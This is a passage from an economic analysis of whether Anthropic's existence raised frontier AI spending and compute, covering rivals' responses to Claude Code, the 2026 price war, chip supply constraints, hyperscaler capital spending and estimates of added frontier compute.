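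That result can reverse when products differ in ways customers value, because a newcomer then gives some people something they could not get before and captures only part of the benefit. Programmers' preference for Claude suggests that the models are not interchangeable, at least for coding. But Mankiw and Whinston asked whether society gets the right number of firms, not how much the industry spends, and a newcomer that benefits customers can still add $20 billion to that spending.

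Large fixed costs also make a replacement less likely. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes fierce competition among developers of large models, but finds economies of scale that could leave only a few of them. If the market had room for just four developers, the other four would probably each have had more customers without Anthropic, but investors would have had a reason to finance another developer if there was room for more.

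Rivalry can also change what developers do without changing how much they spend. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can finish sooner by skipping safety precautions. More teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill and when each team strongly dislikes another winning. The teams also become more reckless as they learn about one another's abilities. A developer in this model responds to a new competitor by taking less care, but its budget could stay the same. Spending figures would then not show the effect that worries many of Anthropic's critics.

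### How rivals responded to Claude

Riggs's 2024 post on Claude 3 was an early attempt to work out what a rival would do. He thought that talk of "race dynamics" conflated the fear that OpenAI would test its models less before releasing them with the fear that it would move resources from alignment to capabilities. If OpenAI brought its next release forward by three months, he reasoned, it would have to reduce safety tests or product tests, because it could hardly skimp on training a model that was supposed to beat Claude.

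Riggs judged it unlikely that Claude 3 would hasten OpenAI's next model. He thought moving alignment researchers to capabilities work would be inefficient because they had different skills and motives. Google had also published its results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 appeared, so Anthropic could be responsible only for the pressure Claude 3 added. Riggs was reasoning from outside OpenAI and had no record of its decisions.

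Better evidence came two years later. Mint's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects* reports that in March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told staff that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call". She said the company must not be distracted by "side quests", and its leaders were deciding which projects to drop so that it could concentrate on programmers and business customers. The immediate cause was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had become many engineers' favourite. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, had more than two million weekly users by then, nearly four times as many as at the start of the year.

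OpenAI then closed its video generator, Sora, according to Mint's *Google taps Sergey Brin to lead a specialized AI strike team*. Riggs had thought OpenAI might take resources from both Sora and its business products, but the business products gained resources. A video generator is not a general-purpose model, so any chips that moved from Sora to OpenAI's coding models increased spending on frontier AI even if the company's total budget stayed the same. But use of Sora had already stopped growing, so OpenAI might have closed it without pressure from Anthropic.

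Google responded similarly in April 2026, forming a team to close the gap with Claude in coding. Its co-founder Sergey Brin, who no longer has an executive title, told researchers that they must urgently catch up. The Indian Express' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that he addressed hundreds of staff that month, as Anthropic was previewing its Mythos model, and used his influence to steer resources towards systems that can improve themselves. When Google reorganised DeepMind in August, some researchers feared for projects unrelated to Gemini. If Google moved money or chips from those projects to Gemini because of Claude, that would also be induced spending.

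But Google was also responding to OpenAI, whose new models had helped put Gemini behind again. Brin had urged staff on in much the same way after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Without Anthropic, he would still have wanted to overtake OpenAI, though Google might have put less emphasis on coding.

Microsoft's clearest known response was to spend less with Anthropic. According to Mint's *OpenAI to cut AI pricing amid growing competition from Anthropic*, Microsoft urged employees to stop using Claude Code and switch to its own coding tool. That may have given its engineers more reason to improve the tool, but Microsoft also had the ordinary motive of not wanting to pay another company for something it sells itself.

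| Response | Main cause | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Brin urges on Google's staff after November 2022 | ChatGPT | None connected with Anthropic |
| Altman declares a "code red" at OpenAI, December 2025 | Gemini 3 | Rivals' progress generally |
| OpenAI gives up side projects, March 2026 | Claude Code | Scarce chips, a planned share sale |
| Google forms a coding team, April 2026 | Claude's lead in coding | OpenAI's new models |
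| Microsoft moves staff off Claude Code, 2026 | Its own competing tool | The cost of Claude Code |
| OpenAI offers companies free use of Codex, June 2026 | Claude Code | A planned share sale |
| OpenAI cuts the price of a small model by 80 per cent, July 2026 | Chinese models | Anthropic, lower running costs |

These are changes of priority, and no public budget shows OpenAI, Google or Microsoft raising its total AI spending because of Claude. The timing is also evidence against Anthropic being the main cause of OpenAI's largest purchases. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI bought a great deal of computing capacity in the year before June 2026. Much of that buying came before Simo's warning. 凤凰网 reports that Altman at first bet OpenAI's growth on ChatGPT subscriptions, and that Claude Code's success then showed him a larger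 opportunity in selling tools to software developers and their employers.

That last point affects the contest model as well as OpenAI's plans. If Anthropic showed its rivals that businesses would pay far more for AI than they had expected, it made the prize larger. With five developers and a prize 10 per cent bigger, total spending in the model is $880 billion, which is $130 billion more than four developers would spend competing for the original prize. OpenAI could have found the same customers without Anthropic, but perhaps later.

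### The price war of 2026

If competition reduces what developers stand to earn, the effect is most likely to appear in prices. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. By June 2026 many businesses were complaining about their bills, and Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reported that Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much as V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. New software let companies send easy tasks to cheap models and save the expensive ones for difficult work. Executives who used it told the Wall Street Journal that this could cut the cost of some work by as much as 95 per cent.

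Some of OpenAI's discounts were aimed at Anthropic. That month it offered companies two free months of Codex if they switched from a rival's tool, mainly Claude Code, and Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50 per cent until 13 July (Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026)). OpenAI was also considering broader price cuts, partly because it expected Anthropic to cut prices too.

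The broader cuts in July fell on OpenAI's cheaper models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that the company cut the price of its small model, Luna, by 80 per cent and its mid-sized one, Terra, by 20 per cent, but left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, found from OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost that Luna, at its old price, would have compared poorly with a DeepSeek model. Sol cost about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5, which had come out six days before the cut. If OpenAI had been concerned mainly about Anthropic, Sol would have been the obvious model to discount.

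Google was pushing prices down too. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could significantly reduce AI model prices amid rising competition* (2026) reports that Google cut the price of its most expensive subscription from $250 to $200 a month and added one at $100. Google also claimed that Gemini 3.5 Flash could cost up to 70 per cent less than rival frontier models for some work. So Chinese developers and Google would have put pressure on OpenAI's prices even without Anthropic.

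Anthropic mostly followed on price. In September it cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent, and Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. But according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic took a hard line on discounts in private negotiations once large customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

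The quarterly figures below show the effect on Anthropic's revenue. The first two rows are calculated from its half-year revenue and the growth rates that Yeni Şafak reports.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | Not calculated |
| Second | About $11.6 billion | 145% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% |

Revenue was still growing quickly, but the quarterly increase fell from nearly $7 billion in the second quarter to about $5 billion in the third. The price war can explain only part of the slowdown, since Anthropic cut its prices near the end of the quarter. Thezvi blames several models that users disliked, restrictions on how Fable handled customers' data, and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra.

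In June the Wall Street Journal warned that a price war could widen both companies' losses. Anthropic's losses had not widened by September. Business Today puts its operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion before the items excluded from the adjusted figure. But revenue for each dollar of compute fell that quarter, so the business was becoming less profitable at the margin even as it grew.

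OpenAI publishes much less. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that its business sales doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's costs, so they cannot tell whether it made those sales at a loss. If it did, the price war left it with less of its own money for research and a greater need for investors.

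Falling prices do not have to reduce the profit that developers compete for. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing text with AI had dropped 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Its analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argued that even another 90 per cent cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. He was talking about customers' spending, however, and developers' profit can need a larger rise in usage to recover. If a developer charges $10 for work that costs it $5 to supply, then cuts the price to $8, usage must rise by a quarter to restore its revenue and by two-thirds to restore its profit.

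Customers have also continued to pay extra for the best models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, free-to-download models handled more than half the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money spent. This suggests cheap models had taken much of the routine work, but leading the market was still profitable.

The industry's total spending would have fallen if Anthropic had reduced the prize by more than 6.25 per cent, and this evidence cannot rule that out. But a net reduction of that size looks unlikely, because the deepest price cuts had other causes and Claude Code probably enlarged the market for everyone. OpenAI and Google also moved resources into coding, so induced spending was more likely than not positive by 2026. It was probably closer to zero in 2024, when Claude 3 was one of several models that had caught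 up with GPT-4 and OpenAI showed no sign of changing course.

The size of the effect depends mainly on how many of the redirected chips and researchers would otherwise have been used outside frontier model development. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to go public, and its prospectus may show how its research spending changed in the months after it closed Sora.

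## From money to compute: when extra spending buys more chips

Rivals that move resources into frontier models all need training chips from much the same factories. When those factories are at full capacity, extra money mostly raises chip prices. So even if Anthropic increased the industry's spending, it may have increased the world's computing power by much less.

### Splitting extra spending between price and quantity

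The supply elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. Spending is price times quantity, so for small changes a rise of *s* per cent in spending is the sum of a rise of *p* per cent in price and *q* per cent in quantity. By definition *q* = *ep*, which gives

*p* = *s*/(1 + *e*) and *q* = *se*/(1 + *e*).

The table shows the result when spending on AI compute rises by 10 per cent.

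| Supply elasticity *e* | Rise in compute | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Suppose a new developer does all the extra spending, while everyone else still spends what used to buy 100 units of compute. When *e* is 0.5, the newcomer gets about 9 units, and the higher price leaves the others with about 6 fewer, so about two-thirds of the newcomer's compute would otherwise have gone to other buyers. When *e* is 3, that share is about a quarter.

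The buyers who lose out may not be frontier developers. A social network might train a smaller system for choosing advertisements, or a start-up might rent fewer chips. Compute for frontier AI can therefore increase even when the world's total doesn't, and the size of the increase depends on who would otherwise have used the chips.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much compute each of the largest American developers uses. It measures this in H100-equivalents, based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at low-precision arithmetic. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The figures below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

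| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range | Share of a world total of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
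| Everyone else | About 9.9 million | Not estimated | 62% |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips enter use about three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million chips were in use, and the five developers' share was about half rather than 38 per cent.

The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana alone at about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimated about 209,000 H100-equivalents from Anthropic's reported cloud spending and rental prices. Comparing that with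 the memo-based estimate suggests that Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Anthropic's growth rate is less certain because the two estimates use different methods.

If Anthropic's growth had taken chips from all other users in proportion to how many each had, about a third of those chips would have come from the other four developers. The actual share could be higher, because frontier developers want the same new chips in large clusters, or lower, because small buyers are the first to stop buying when prices rise.

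### What held back supply in 2026

Renting a given chip usually gets cheaper as newer ones come out. An H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. But in the first months of 2026, rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more than its compute could supply. Downing notes that when Anthropic lacks capacity, it rents more at short notice, which typically costs more per unit. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were unwilling to provide everything Anthropic asked for, so it turned to more expensive suppliers. Its first contract with SpaceX, worth up to $15 billion a year, would come to about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour if it covered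 only the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's average price in 2024 at about $1.95. The contract also covered part of a second data centre, so the real price was lower than $5.70, but it probably still included a substantial premium.

TSMC cannot add chip factories quickly. It had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*. A plant for 3-nanometre chips that it had just added to its plans in Taiwan will not start volume production until the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona plant will not be ready until the third quarter of 2027, although the building is complete. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* shows that a late surge in orders can change little. TSMC raised its 2026 sales forecast from July's but kept its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion.

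The shortage has strengthened TSMC's bargaining position (Chen 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*), but TSMC still seems to charge less than its customers would pay. Its gross margin fell 1.3 percentage points to 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, though the cost of running new foreign plants may explain some of that. A supplier that holds its price down has to ration its output. The formula above assumes that price alone decides who gets the chips, but under rationing some extra money buys no chips at first because the buyer has to wait in a queue.

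Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, was scarcer than the processors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. A year later TSMC still reported strong demand for its packaging, and its chairman said the gap between supply and demand in AI remained large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限*.

Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, which gives it more sellers to choose from. But all three companies' chips need advanced packaging and fast memory. According to Epoch AI's rough figures, Anthropic may have been using more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Some of the packaging and memory in those chips could otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

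Computing power can still grow quickly when a better chip design reaches the factories. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer ones were more powerful, so the total compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Broadcom presumably reserved the factory capacity long before, so the jump is weak evidence of how fast suppliers could respond to a new order.

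Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at 63 per cent of component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Some of that increase may reflect chips that carry more memory. At a 63 per cent share, a 10 per cent rise in memory prices adds 6.3 per cent to the cost of a chip's components.

Memory makers can also switch production from phones and computers to AI, so the supply available to AI companies is more elastic than total supply. TSMC said in October that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, as one would expect if AI companies were outbidding phone makers.

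Electricity limits AI companies more through delay than through price. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Running it for six years, about as long as servers last, costs $5.4 billion. Even if all of that went on electricity and the price of electricity doubled, the total cost of building and running the data centre over six years would rise by only an eighth. AI companies can therefore afford to outbid most other users of electricity, but they may have to wait years for a grid connection. Some install their own generators, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

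Data centres also take time to build. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. Microsoft had the money for this capacity but could not get it on time. The delays held back only about 3 per cent of its budget.

### How spending finances new capacity

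The largest buyers of AI chips rent much of their capacity to others or use it in their own products. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Four of the five raised their budgets sharply in 2026. In the table, Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats Financial Times reporting, and the other figures come from Fitzgerald.

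| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | About $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

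The quarterly total was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier, but not all of it bought AI chips that were ready to use. Some of the money went to data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, or to maintaining existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

Over several years, though, supply has kept up well with spending. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The big cloud companies' capital spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year, and the computing power a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30 per cent a year. Together these would increase the computing power sold by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.7 × 1.3).

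Actual growth was faster, so rising chip prices do not seem to have used up much of the extra spending. This suggests that *e* is well above 1 over two or three years, even if it is below 1 over a few months. It is only a rough measure of elasticity, because AI chips also took a growing share of capital budgets.

In 2026 Anthropic took over existing capacity and ordered new capacity. Its quickest source was SpaceX's existing data centres, which would cost $3.75 billion a quarter at the rate agreed in May. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to nearly $10 billion in the third. Much of that increase therefore probably paid for capacity that existed before Anthropic wanted it.

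Anthropic's longer contracts are more likely to add capacity. The company usually buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, which gives suppliers time to order chips and finish buildings, though not to build a new chip factory. Under the Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land and electricity and run the data centres, while Anthropic rents the equipment on five-year leases. A signed lease helps those partners borrow. The leases can affect TSMC's plans only indirectly, if Broadcom and Google order more chips and TSMC believes their demand will last.

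Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not begun. It also said it was building up an inventory of TPU systems to sell. It did not name Anthropic or any other customer. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google equal about an eighth of the $924 billion, but this gives only a sense of scale, since Google's commitments also cover Gemini, search and other cloud customers.

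The cost of the capacity Anthropic uses gives another estimate of its share of the construction boom. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put that capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 1.4. At $38 billion a gigawatt, building the additional capacity would cost $137 billion to $175 billion, or about a sixth of global capital spending on AI, which was approaching $1 trillion a year. The real share is lower, because some of the additional capacity is in data centres that already existed, such as Colossus 1.

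### Customers' money and investors' money

In 2025 Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and spent about $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure. Even if all of the revenue had gone toward that spending, investors would have paid for more than a third of it.

By 2026 Anthropic's revenue was well above its compute costs. Hindustan Times reports an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter, although other costs, such as salaries, left the company with an operating loss for the first half of the year.

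Only a small share of investors' money has paid for compute so far. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to about $2.5 billion in 2024. Its total since 2023 had reached about $29 billion by September 2026, and customer revenue covered part of this. Investors had put about $258 billion into the company by the end of November. Most of the chips this capital might buy did not yet exist.

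The capital still influences what Anthropic orders, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that has plenty of cash. Dario Amodei has said that a company goes bankrupt if it buys enough capacity for tenfold revenue growth in a year and revenue grows only fivefold. A large cash reserve lets Anthropic survive a smaller overestimate, so it can order more.

Downing calculates that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter, so it would have to rise by more than half to cover those contracts alone.

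Compute that customers pay for isn't all additional either. Without Claude, many businesses would have bought more from OpenAI or Google, and those companies would have spent some of the revenue on chips. The tests in earlier sections suggest that most of the investors' money was new to frontier AI. The proportion is probably lower for customers' money, because anyone who wanted a coding assistant in 2026 had several good alternatives. But some of that money was new, because Claude Code probably enlarged the market.

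### Total compute without Anthropic in 2023, 2026 and 2030

Let *a* be Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute and *n* the part of its demand that would not have existed without it. The extra demand is *an*. From the formula for quantity, the world's total compute rises by

*ane*/(1 + *e*).

The remaining *an*/(1 + *e*) comes from other users. If a fraction *v* of that would have gone to other frontier developers, frontier compute rises by

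*an*(1 − *v*/(1 + *e*)).

| Year | *a* | *n* | *e* | *v* | Added to all AI compute | Added to frontier compute, as a share of all AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | 6% | 6.6% |

All the inputs are judgements, and the figures leave out any change in rivals' spending, which could raise or lower them. For 2023, Anthropic's $433 million would have rented about 16,000 H100s for the whole year at $3 an hour. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s by that December. Whatever the values of *n* and *e*, Anthropic was too small to have much effect on the total number of chips, so other companies would have used nearly all of the chips it used.

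The 10 per cent for 2026 assumes that Anthropic's compute quadruples during the year while the world's triples, in line with Epoch AI's expectations in May. On these figures, removing Anthropic would leave the world with almost as many AI chips but noticeably less compute for frontier models, because more of the chips would be used to recommend videos or run smaller companies' software. If frontier developers used about 45 per cent of the world's AI compute that year, Anthropic increased their combined compute by about 9 per cent.

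By 2030 the answer depends mainly on whether suppliers keep expanding. If *e* were still 0.5, the addition to the world's compute would fall from 6 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If suppliers did expand but rivals would have found most of Anthropic's customers by then, so that *n* was only 0.2, the addition would be 3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent if *n* were 0.7. Frontier developers would also have fewer other users to take chips from. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the rest and use about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply.

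Money may then become the main obstacle, which it was not in 2026. Weinberg reports that Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares Management, said companies plan to spend about $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. Until recently the largest of them could pay for construction from their profits, but Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies in the capital-spending table had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous year, down 70 per cent. If they cannot borrow any more, some new data centres will depend on outside capital. A developer that has already raised a quarter of a trillion dollars could then pay for capacity that nobody else would finance.
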